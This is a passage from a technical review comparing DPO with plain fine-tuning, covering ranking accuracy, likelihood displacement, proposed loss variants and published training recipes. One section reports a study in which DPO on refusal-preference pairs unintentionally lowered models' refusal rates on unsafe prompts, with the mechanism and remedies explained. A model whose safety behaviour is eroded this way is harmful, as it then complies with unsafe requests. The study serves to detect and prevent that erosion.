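Developers can also build the opposite bias into the data. *Holistic Capability Preservation* (2025), a report on a compact reasoning model, describes 20,000 pairs meant to reduce repetition and redundancy. Simple rules, such as favouring longer outputs, picked the rejected answers. The developers added 3,000 pairs curated by people and report better formatting and performance after DPO. They trained on all the pairs together, so the improvement can't be credited to the length rule alone. A rule like this would need close monitoring, since DPO can exaggerate brevity just as it exaggerates verbosity.

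### Data conditions that favour each method

Plain fine-tuning is the safer choice when the training answers are clearly better than the model's own and there are fewer than about 1,000 of them. It is also safer when nobody has checked the rankings, or when the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones mainly in style. Tajwar and colleagues add that plain fine-tuning can be enough when the starting model already gives the best answers fairly often, because training then has to shift little probability toward them.

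Ranking-based training works better than plain fine-tuning when the model is already as good as the available answers and someone can still tell which of two answers is better. DPO usually still works when 10 or 20 percent of the preference labels are randomly wrong, if there are enough pairs. Fresh samples from the model help most when good answers are rare, provided the reward model scores them reliably.

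The hardest case is a dataset with both weak answers and unreliable rankings. Fine-tuning would copy the weak answers, and DPO gets less signal as the ranking error rate approaches 50 percent. Spending money on a few hundred good answers, or on relabelling the pairs, would then help more than changing the loss function.

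## Measurements of output probabilities after training

A ranking loss is meant to make a model give better answers higher probability than worse ones. Anyone with the model's weights can check this by computing the probability of each answer. Researchers have measured whether the chosen answer ends up more probable than the rejected one, and whether it becomes more probable than it was before training. DPO often does badly on both measures, yet the models it produces often write better answers than they did before training.

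### Ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which a model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen and colleagues measured it for more than a dozen open models on six datasets, with 1,000 examples sampled from each. They compared answers by total log-probability and by average log-probability per token, which doesn't penalize longer answers. However, there is no clear way to make a model generate text according to the average.

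Most of the preference-tuned models scored below 60 percent, and preference training hardly changed their scores. On the Helpful and Harmless test set, with averaged log-probabilities, the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 scored 51.8 percent before DPO and 51.4 after it. Zephyr, which is the same size, went from 49.5 to 50.9.

Scores varied widely between datasets for reasons unrelated to training. On one set of synthetic pairs, several tuned models reached about 95 percent, but the base version of Llama 2 7B scored 93.6 percent. On UltraFeedback, every model scored below 4 percent because it had to put four answers in exactly the right order. Random guessing would get the order right about 4 percent of the time.

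DPO's loss can fall while the model still ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one, so low ranking accuracy doesn't mean that DPO failed to reduce its loss. RRHF's loss does depend on which answer the model ranks higher, which may be why Alpaca's ranking accuracy rose clearly in Yuan and colleagues' test.

### What perfect training would achieve

Some wrong rankings would remain even if training worked perfectly, because DPO also holds the model to its reference. Chen and colleagues calculated how many. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen answer and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best solution satisfies

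$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If 80 percent of raters prefer the chosen answer, the last factor is $4^{10}$, or about a million, at a β of 0.1. That is enough to make the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one if the rejected answer starts with a log-probability lead of less than 13.9. At a β of 0.5, the factor is only 16, which can overcome a lead of at most 2.8.

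The formula depends on how many raters preferred each answer, so Chen and colleagues used AlpacaFarm pairs that several people had rated. With averaged log-probabilities, the DPO version of Zephyr ranked 54 percent of these pairs correctly, while perfect training would have reached 98 percent at the median β they considered. With summed log-probabilities, the figures were 42 and 99 percent. Across four models, the shortfall ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

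This comparison is somewhat unfair to the open models because the formula describes a model trained on the same pairs it is tested on, while the open models were trained mostly on other data. Part of their shortfall may therefore be a failure to generalize.

### How hard a pair is to correct

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on the Helpful and Harmless dataset and tracked how the models ranked the training pairs. When Pythia's loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because the gap between preferred and rejected responses widened in pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

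The more the reference model favors the rejected answer, the harder the pair is to correct. Let $c$ be the rejected answer's log-probability minus the preferred answer's under the reference model. The trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if its DPO loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The table shows how far the loss must fall from its starting value of 0.693 when β is 0.1.

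| Rejected answer's initial lead | Loss needed to correct the order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.313 |
| 30 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

A lead of 50 is not extreme for long answers, since an average difference of 0.25 per token produces it in 200 tokens. The pairs that Chen and colleagues identified as hard were much longer than the easy ones, which generally had less ambiguous labels. The formula uses only the reference model's probabilities, so a developer can find the hard pairs before training starts. Chen and colleagues recommend starting from a stronger reference model or collecting new preferences during training.

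### When ranking accuracy follows win rate

A model can learn to rank recorded answers without learning to write better ones, as BRIO did when trained on its ranking loss alone. Chen and colleagues measured both abilities at several points in the DPO training of Pythia 2.8B to see when they occur together. They used GPT-4 to judge the model's answers to 500 training prompts.

Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights were close to their starting values. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still improving at that point, so it could not be used to detect the fall in win rate.

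The researchers then varied the strength of the reference term in the loss from zero to twice its normal value. The two measures agreed more closely when the term was stronger. Ranking accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide early in a run but a poor way to decide when to stop.

### Likelihood displacement with one-token answers

Likelihood displacement occurs when training reduces the ranking loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it benign when the lost probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. The chosen answer often remains more probable than the rejected one throughout training, so displacement is a different problem from low ranking accuracy.

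To rule out long answers and large datasets as causes, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement. They first gave the models a short stage of plain fine-tuning on 1,000 such prompts, then ran 100 steps of DPO on one of them. They repeated this with ten different prompts and left out runs in which the loss ever rose. The table shows the largest average fall in the chosen token's probability.

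| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Opposing or doubtful tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The most worrying shifts came from pairs with similar meanings. For example, when a model learned to prefer "No" to "Never", probability could move to "Yes". The shift was harmless when Llama learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", because probability moved to other spellings of "yes".

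These figures measure the fall from the highest point in a run to a later low, so they sometimes overstate how large and lasting the effect was. In OLMo's runs with "Yes" over "No", for example, "Yes" gained 0.87 in the first five steps and was still 0.18 above its starting value after 100 steps. Most of what it lost in between went to "Yes" with a space in front. In the runs with "No" over "Never", the harmful shift was temporary, so whether the model would have given the wrong answer depended on when training stopped. "Yes" had gained 0.40 by step 5, but by step 25 it was no longer among the three tokens with the largest gains, and "no" with a space in front had gained 0.90.

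IPO produced similar but usually smaller shifts. Razin and colleagues ran it at a tenth of DPO's learning rate because higher rates made it unstable, so the smaller shifts aren't evidence that IPO is safer.

### Why similar answers cause displacement

This happens because of how a model computes its logits. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, and stores another list, a token vector, for each token in its vocabulary. To get a token's logit, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, which also changes the logits of all the other tokens.

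Suppose the token vectors have only two entries, with "No" at (−2, 0), "Never" at (−3, 1) and "Yes" at (2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives the direction (1, −1). The table shows the effect of moving the hidden embedding half a unit in this direction while keeping the token vectors fixed.

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
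| Never | −2 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Yes | +1 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

After DPO training, "No" is more than five times as probable as "Never", up from twice as probable, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the model's most probable answer has changed from "No" to "Yes". The two negative words share most of their meaning, and subtracting one word's vector from the other's removes that shared part. The remaining vector happens to point toward "Yes".

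Real training also adjusts the token vectors, which pushes "No" up directly, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's probability can't fall if the hidden embedding stays fixed, which agrees with the earlier three-answer example.

For longer answers, they derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen answer, and $\mathbf{b}$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

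$$\text{CHES}=\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}-\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert^2.$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly and predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. If $\mathbf{a}$ is (10, 0), the score is −100 when $\mathbf{b}$ is (0, 10), 0 when $\mathbf{b}$ is also (10, 0), and +100 when $\mathbf{b}$ is (20, 0). Pairs with a long rejected answer tend to score high, as in the last case, because the embeddings of different answers usually point in broadly similar directions, so extra tokens make $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}$ larger.

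The CHES score simplifies the theory by giving every pair of positions the same positive weight, although in real models only about 69 percent of those weights are positive. The score still worked well when Razin and colleagues tested it. They sorted UltraFeedback pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained separate models on each group. In all the models they tested, the chosen answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores. The chosen answers became more probable in the groups with low scores.

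### A model that learned to refuse less often

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They took about 370 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and sampled two answers to each from the model they were going to train. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model decided between two answers of the same kind. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO, solely to make it refuse.

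After training, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. IPO caused the same problem.

Both starting models already refused most of the time, so more than 70 percent of the pairs contained two refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another is like training it to prefer "No" to "Never". Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of harmful answers, was enough to cause the drop. The models generated all the answers themselves, so on-policy sampling doesn't prevent displacement. It can make displacement more likely, because a consistent model tends to produce two similar answers.

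The researchers used the highest learning rate that still reduced the loss, $5\times10^{-6}$. This is at least five times the best rates for ranking methods in Gorbatovski and colleagues' search, so the damage might be smaller at more typical rates. They also didn't try plain fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, which would have shown whether the ranking loss or the data caused the damage.

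### Filtering, clearer pairs and a fine-tuning term

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies: adding a fine-tuning term, keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, and replacing the data with human-labelled pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer. The table shows how much the log-probability of the preferred answers changed, averaged over three runs.

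| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a fine-tuning term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on clearly different pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

All three remedies prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering raised the refusal rate more than the fine-tuning term did, even though the preferred answers still lost much of their probability with filtering. The fine-tuning term completely reversed that loss. Ranking the remedies by the probability of the preferred answers would therefore put them in the wrong order.

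The fine-tuning term adds a weight that has to be tuned. The best weight was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma, and with IPO it was 1,000 for both. The weights for Gemma and IPO were the largest the researchers tried, so larger ones might have worked better. However, in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, ORPO did better without the term after a separate fine-tuning stage.

Computing CHES scores takes only one pass over the data, without any training, but the filter then discards almost all of the pairs, keeping about 18 here. Keeping up to 15 percent worked as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. If the filtered runs also lasted one epoch with 32 pairs per batch, the model received a single update instead of about 12, so some of the benefit could come from training less. A comparison with 18 randomly chosen pairs would help settle this. The researchers also didn't test whether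 filtering improves general chat training.

The clearly different pairs needed human labels and came from other models. Training on them used a fifth of the learning rate, so the large gains in probability aren't due to the data alone.

### Near-identical pairs and DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues (2024) had already linked displacement to pairs that differ by only a few tokens. The DPO loss gives some support to this idea. Tokens before the first difference have the same context in both answers, so they add equally to both log-probabilities and cancel in the loss. If two worked solutions differ only in their final number, the loss does not directly reward the correct steps before it, and those steps can become less probable as a side effect of other updates.

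Pal and colleagues proposed a modified loss, DPO-Positive (DPOP). Razin and colleagues group it with methods that add a fine-tuning term to DPO. A fine-tuning term directly addresses this weakness because it raises the probability of every token in the chosen answer, including those shared with the rejected answer. Li's test of 20 losses was too small to show whether DPOP improves on DPO.

However, the number of differing tokens doesn't reliably predict displacement. When Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, the order had little relation to how the chosen answers' probability changed. That probability rose even in most of the groups with similar wording. Their test used general chat data, so edit distance might still matter in a dataset made mostly of pairs that differ by a digit or a word.

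### DPO-Shift

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, also attribute displacement to similar answers. They found an UltraFeedback pair in which both answers are the single word "Female" and another in which the main difference is a phrase identifying a character as the protagonist. Their remedy weakens the downward push on the rejected answer. With $h_\theta$ for an answer's log-ratio, as before, the loss is

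$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w)-f\,h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big),$$

where $f$ is normally between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 gives DPO.

DPO uses an $f$ of 1. If the two answers in a pair are identical, its upward and downward pushes cancel exactly, and the model learns nothing from the pair. With an $f$ of 0.95, an upward push of 0.025β remains at the start of training, which works like a small amount of plain fine-tuning. With an $f$ of 1.05, the remaining push is downward and lowers the probability of everything the two answers share. Yang and colleagues tried this value on Llama 3 8B, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

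A smaller $f$ protects the chosen answers better but also makes the model worse at distinguishing them from the rejected ones. Yang and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 multi-turn questions and scores answers from 1 to 10. The table shows some of the results. In the last row, $f$ rose gradually from 0.95 to 1 during training.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
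|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f rising from 0.95 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Ten of the 32 configurations tested across both models scored above DPO. The best gain was about 0.2 points for each model, and the best setting differed between them. Picking the best of 16 scores on an 80-question test would probably produce an apparent gain even if the true quality were the same.

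The effect on output probabilities was much larger. Perplexity on held-out chosen answers was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after DPO-Shift with a fixed $f$ of 0.95. However, neither model trained with that setting scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues report that DPO-Shift also won direct comparisons when $f$ was close to 1, but they had asked the judge to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favors a method designed to keep such answers probable.

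### Remedies proposed in 2026

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) changes the penalty that keeps the model close to its reference model. Let $t$ be an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. DPO uses $\log t$ for each answer, while the paper's loss, SquaredPO, uses $(\log t)/t$. The penalty therefore grows much faster as the chosen answer becomes less likely. At half the answer's reference probability, its term is −1.39 instead of −0.69, and at a tenth it is −23 instead of −2.3.

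In the new formula, the value of $(\log t)/t$ is highest when $t$ is about 2.7, so raising the chosen answer's probability past that point increases the loss. The loss can then fall only if the rejected answer's probability falls, and the incentive to lower it is stronger than in DPO.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on Reddit summaries and tracked the chosen answers' log-ratios throughout. They report less displacement and less over-optimization than with DPO, but describe the model's performance as competitive, not better. This remedy too affected probabilities more clearly than answer quality.

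*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of displacement: a fall in both answers' probabilities, a concentration of probability on a few confident outputs, and an especially severe fall in answers that were already improbable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue. It counts a trial change to the model as favorable when the chosen answer becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable, which is stricter than requiring only a wider gap between them.

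### Telling harmless from harmful displacement

The probability of one recorded answer can fall without the model's writing getting worse. If every token of a 100-token answer becomes 5 percent less probable, the whole answer becomes about 170 times less probable, but the model may now express the same content in slightly different words. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, because models trained with DPO have done well on many benchmarks. In their own experiment, training on the filtered data improved refusals even though the preferred refusals became much less probable.

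To find out which kind has occurred, developers need to check which answers gained probability. The most direct test is to sample new answers to held-out prompts before and after training and score them for the behavior that training was supposed to change. In the safety experiment, refusal rates revealed the damage even though the falling loss suggested success. General win rates might not have shown it, because a harmful answer can be fluent and detailed.

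Tracking the log-probabilities of other answers also helps. If paraphrases of the chosen answer become more likely as it becomes less likely, the displacement is probably harmless, but a rise in answers known to be harmful is a warning sign. For one-token answers, developers can list the tokens that gained most. They should repeat these checks during training, since OLMo's shift toward "Yes" appeared within five steps and had mostly disappeared by step 25.

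### Plain fine-tuning on the same measures

Plain fine-tuning raises the probability of the chosen answers but doesn't separate them well from the rejected ones. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the rejected answers also became more probable. Yang and colleagues likewise found that both kinds of answer were highly probable after fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several models on chosen answers, ranking accuracy barely rose, which they found unsurprising because the model never learns which answers are worse.

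The two methods therefore fail on different pairs. When both responses in a pair are good refusals, fine-tuning may make both more probable, which does no harm, but DPO can push the model away from refusing. When a correct solution is paired with a very similar one that contains a serious mistake, fine-tuning may also make the mistake more probable, and only the ranking loss directly penalizes the mistake.

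Fine-tuning can also make models more willing to comply with harmful requests, even when the data seem harmless, as in several experiments that Razin and colleagues cite. Their own result with DPO is more striking because every preference label was meant to encourage refusal. Fine-tuning on refusals trains the model directly to produce them, whereas the outcome of DPO also depends on the response each refusal is compared with.

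## What developers' published recipes show

Developers often publish their training settings in a technical report when they release a model. These reports are observational evidence, because nobody trained the same model with both methods under equal conditions. But the developers had good reason to get each stage right, and some of their models are far larger than those in the controlled comparisons, which have at most 8 billion parameters.

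### Llama 3 and Tulu 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training for a model with 405 billion parameters. Each round consisted of plain fine-tuning followed by DPO, both at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Meta's researchers also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially at following precise instructions.

Meta's Llama 3 team changed the DPO loss in two ways to stabilize training. They added a fine-tuning term with a weight of 0.2, partly to keep the chosen answers from losing probability. They also left formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer, out of the loss. When these tokens were included, the model could repeat the end of its answer or stop abruptly. The tokens appear in both answers of a pair, so DPO pushes their probability up in one answer and down in the other. Plain fine-tuning has no such conflict,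 because it only raises the end marker's probability where a good answer ends.

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open recipe for Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The Tulu team chose its preference loss by training an early fine-tuned model on UltraFeedback with several losses and settings. Length-normalized DPO, which divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length, did best. The table shows the average benchmark score after each run with a ranking loss. The fine-tuned model scored 55.7 before this training.

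| Loss | Learning rate | β | Passes over the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 2 | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |
| DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
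| Length-normalized DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | $10^{-7}$ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

Two of the nine runs improved on the starting model, and six made it worse. At a β of 5, one pass over the data raised the score by 1.6 points, while three passes lowered it by 2.3. With three passes, raising β from 2 to 15 only brought the score back to the starting model's level. Each score comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the drop to 46.8 is too large for that.

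The team also varied the learning rate and the number of passes for plain fine-tuning. Two passes worked best, and training longer didn't help. This suggests that fine-tuning works across a wider range of settings, though the comparison isn't quite fair. Fine-tuning starts from a base model that can barely follow instructions, so most reasonable settings improve it, while DPO starts from a model that is already good and is easier to make worse.

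Scores from plain fine-tuning also varied between random seeds in the larger model. The 8-billion-parameter model's average scores ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 across five seeds, while the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6 across three.

### Learning rates in the two stages

Several other open reports give the learning rates for both stages. *OLMo* (2024) describes the first model in a family that later included Olmo 3, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a recent model in that family, and *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for European Portuguese. The ratio in the table is the fine-tuning learning rate divided by the preference-training learning rate, and the last column gives the number of passes over the data in each stage.

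| Model | Fine-tuning rate | Preference rate | Ratio | Preference loss | β | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | $2\times10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 4 | DPO | 0.1 | 3, then 3 |
| Llama 3 405B | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 1 | DPO with fine-tuning term | 0.1 | – |
| Tulu 3 8B | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 10 | Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 2, then 1 |
| Tulu 3 70B | $2\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | 10 | Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 2, then 1 |
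| AMALIA | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 10 | DPO | 0.1 | about 4.25, then 1 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B Instruct | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 25 | Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 2, then 1 |

In every recipe except Llama 3's, the preference stage used a lower learning rate than fine-tuning. The ratio was even larger in *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, which trained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on the developers' released data. It used learning rates of $8\times10^{-5}$ for fine-tuning and $10^{-6}$ for DPO, a ratio of 80.

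The larger ratios don't show that DPO has become more fragile. Between the first OLMo and Olmo Hybrid, the DPO learning rate doubled, while the fine-tuning learning rate rose more than twelvefold. Larger batches may explain part of that rise, since they usually allow higher learning rates and Olmo Hybrid's fine-tuning batches held a million tokens. Olmo Hybrid's developers also used different software for the two stages.

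The preference stage is gentler than its lower learning rate alone suggests, because it also makes fewer updates. AMALIA's developers made about 14,000 updates during fine-tuning, while their 478,000 preference pairs, in batches of 128, give about 3,700. With an optimizer such as Adam, the learning rate roughly limits how far one update can move each weight. If both stages used such an optimizer, the preference stage could move the weights only about 1/37 as far in total.

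The two common values of β, 0.1 for ordinary DPO and 5 for length-normalized DPO, are closer in effect than they look. For two answers of equal length, length-normalized DPO is the same as ordinary DPO with β divided by that length. A β of 5 therefore acts like 0.1 for 50-token answers and like 0.01 for 500-token answers, so recipes that use 5 constrain the model less on long answers than recipes that use 0.1.

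Llama 3's ratio of 1 is the most relevant to the original claim about RRHF, because Yuan and colleagues also trained at their usual fine-tuning rate and both losses included a fine-tuning term. That term may allow a ranking loss to work at such a high rate. But Meta's researchers also masked formatting tokens, used recent preference data and discarded pairs whose answers were too similar, and any of these choices could explain it.

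### Settings and model size

The Tulu team divided the learning rates for both plain fine-tuning and DPO by 2.5 when moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters, so the fine-tuning rate stayed ten times the DPO rate. They lowered the DPO rate partly because developers commonly do so when fine-tuning larger models. They then tested several DPO rates on the larger model with two mixtures of preference data.

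| Learning rate | Earlier mixture | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| $2\times10^{-7}$ | 71.17 | 74.35 |
| $1.5\times10^{-7}$ | 71.12 | – |
| $10^{-7}$ | 71.06 | – |

The rate from the smaller model did best on the earlier mixture, and the lower rate did best on the final one. The data seem to have mattered as much as model size, but chance could explain much of this pattern because the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter models differed by up to 2.6 points between seeds.

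*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 models needed significantly higher learning rates than Tulu 3's. The developers tried five DPO learning rates between $8\times10^{-7}$ and $2.5\times10^{-6}$ on their 32-billion-parameter model, and $2\times10^{-6}$ worked best. That is four times the rate for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, so larger models don't always need lower rates.

In the Olmo 3 family, the DPO learning rate differed more between types of model than between sizes. The Think models, which write long reasoning before answering, used $8\times10^{-8}$ at 7 billion parameters and $7\times10^{-8}$ at 32 billion. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers directly, used $10^{-6}$, more than twelve times the rate for the Think model of the same size. All three used length-normalized DPO with a β of 5 for one pass over the data.

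*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) covers models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and both plain fine-tuning and preference training were harder to use on the smallest. Plain fine-tuning on reasoning examples left the 3-billion-parameter model brittle and wordy, and some of its answers repeated endlessly. The developers solved this by training it to match a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the recorded one. The 3-billion-parameter base model was also more sensitive to fine-tuning hyperparameters than the larger two. In the preference stage, the two larger reasoning models improved substantially on chat benchmarks. The smallest showed no significant gain on public benchmarks, although it did better in the company's own human evaluations.

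### Safeguards and merged checkpoints

Several teams used other safeguards besides a low learning rate during preference training. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training with DPO-Positive, which penalizes the model when the probability of a chosen answer falls below its probability under the reference model. The developers used a penalty weight of 2.5, a β of 0.05 and a constant learning rate of $7\times10^{-7}$.

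Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained with four passes of fine-tuning and then Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a variant of DPO. Hugging Face chose APO because it had a reputation for stability and scored higher in internal tests. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' search, however, one version of APO was among the pointwise losses that did worse than ordinary DPO.

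The Ministral developers used online DPO, which samples two new answers from the current model and has a reward model compare them. They replaced the hard label with the reward model's estimated probability that each answer is better. They also rescaled the loss to make its size less dependent on β, which addresses the interaction between β and the learning rate that Kruzhilov described. They automatically treated any answer that fell into an endless loop as the rejected one.

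Many teams also merged checkpoints, which means averaging the weights of several saved models.

| Model | Choice of checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Average of models trained with different data or settings, at each stage |
| Tulu 3 | Best single fine-tuning run for each size |
| Bielik 11B v2 | Equal merge of three models from different points in one preference run |
| SmolLM3 | Merge of preference checkpoints, then 10 percent of a checkpoint from before fine-tuning |
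| Olmo 3 Think | Merge of two fine-tuned checkpoints with different learning rates, then the best preference run from a sweep |

The Olmo developers swept the size of the preference dataset as well as the learning rate, because they had found that stopping early was important for good results. Merging and sweeping both make a release less dependent on any single run, but they also hide how much individual runs varied in both fine-tuning and preference training.

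### Regressions after the preference stage

*Olmo 3* reports scores after every stage, so drops are easy to find. The table shows some of these drops alongside two of the largest gains. IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Model and test | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think, MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| 7B Think, IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
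| 32B Think, IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| 32B Instruct, safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| 32B Instruct, MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| 32B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

When the developers evaluated the same model repeatedly, the standard deviation was typically 0.25 points on MATH and 0.88 on IFEval. The 2-point fall on MATH is therefore much too large to be evaluation noise, while the fall on IFEval is less certain. Neither standard deviation includes variation between training runs.

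Reinforcement learning later reversed the declines in mathematics and instruction following, but only a small part of the decline in safety. It also lowered the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's AlpacaEval 2 score by almost 10 points, so ranking losses aren't the only cause of regressions.

AMALIA's developers also saw scores decline in the preference stage. They suspected that their reward model favored answers that didn't strictly follow the task's constraints, and they added preference pairs aimed at mathematics and instruction following. If they were right, the problem was in the rankings, and a model trained with a more stable loss would have learned the same bad preference.

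SmolLM3 got worse at handling long texts. Hugging Face traced the decline to an earlier stage of training on reasoning data, but also noted that the preference data contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens. The final merge restored the base model's score on a long-text benchmark.

Llama 3's developers found that fine-tuning only on short texts made the model significantly worse at long ones, so they added some long examples. DPO on short texts did no such harm, provided the fine-tuned model was already good with long texts. The developers suspected that this was because DPO made fewer updates. The preference stage may therefore have seemed safe here because it was short, rather than because of its loss function.

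### More fine-tuning on the same answers

The Olmo developers compared DPO with further fine-tuning on the chosen answers, using a development version of the 7-billion-parameter Think model. The chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B. The model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before this training, 64.5 after more fine-tuning and 72.9 after DPO. Fine-tuning lowered all ten scores, one of them by 11.9 points, while DPO lowered three, by at most 4.5 points. On this dataset, DPO was more robust in both the average and the worst case.

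The developers blame the quality of the chosen answers, but Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, well above the model being trained. Another possible reason is that the developers checked many of the original fine-tuning answers for correctness, such as those on coding, but filtered the chosen answers only by topic and for mentions of other models' identities. Fine-tuning only on chosen answers that pass correctness checks would show how much of the damage came from mistakes.

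*Ministral 3* reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either fine-tuning alone or DPO on fixed pairs. Its developers also found that small models learned more from a teacher trained on preferences than from one that was only fine-tuned, and that this advantage remained after the small models' own preference training. Plain fine-tuning can therefore pass on some of the benefit of a ranking method if the teacher was trained with one.

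### The preference stage and reinforcement learning

Some recent recipes add reinforcement learning but keep the preference stage. The Olmo 3 models go through fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning, with rewards from automatic checks and judge models. The Ministral reasoning models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt, followed by online DPO. The Ministral Instruct models and SmolLM3 have a preference stage but no separate reinforcement learning stage.

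When *Olmo 3* appeared, most of the recent reasoning-model projects had left out preference training. Olmo 3's developers tested the value of each stage on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, with one run per combination.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 70.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 72.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
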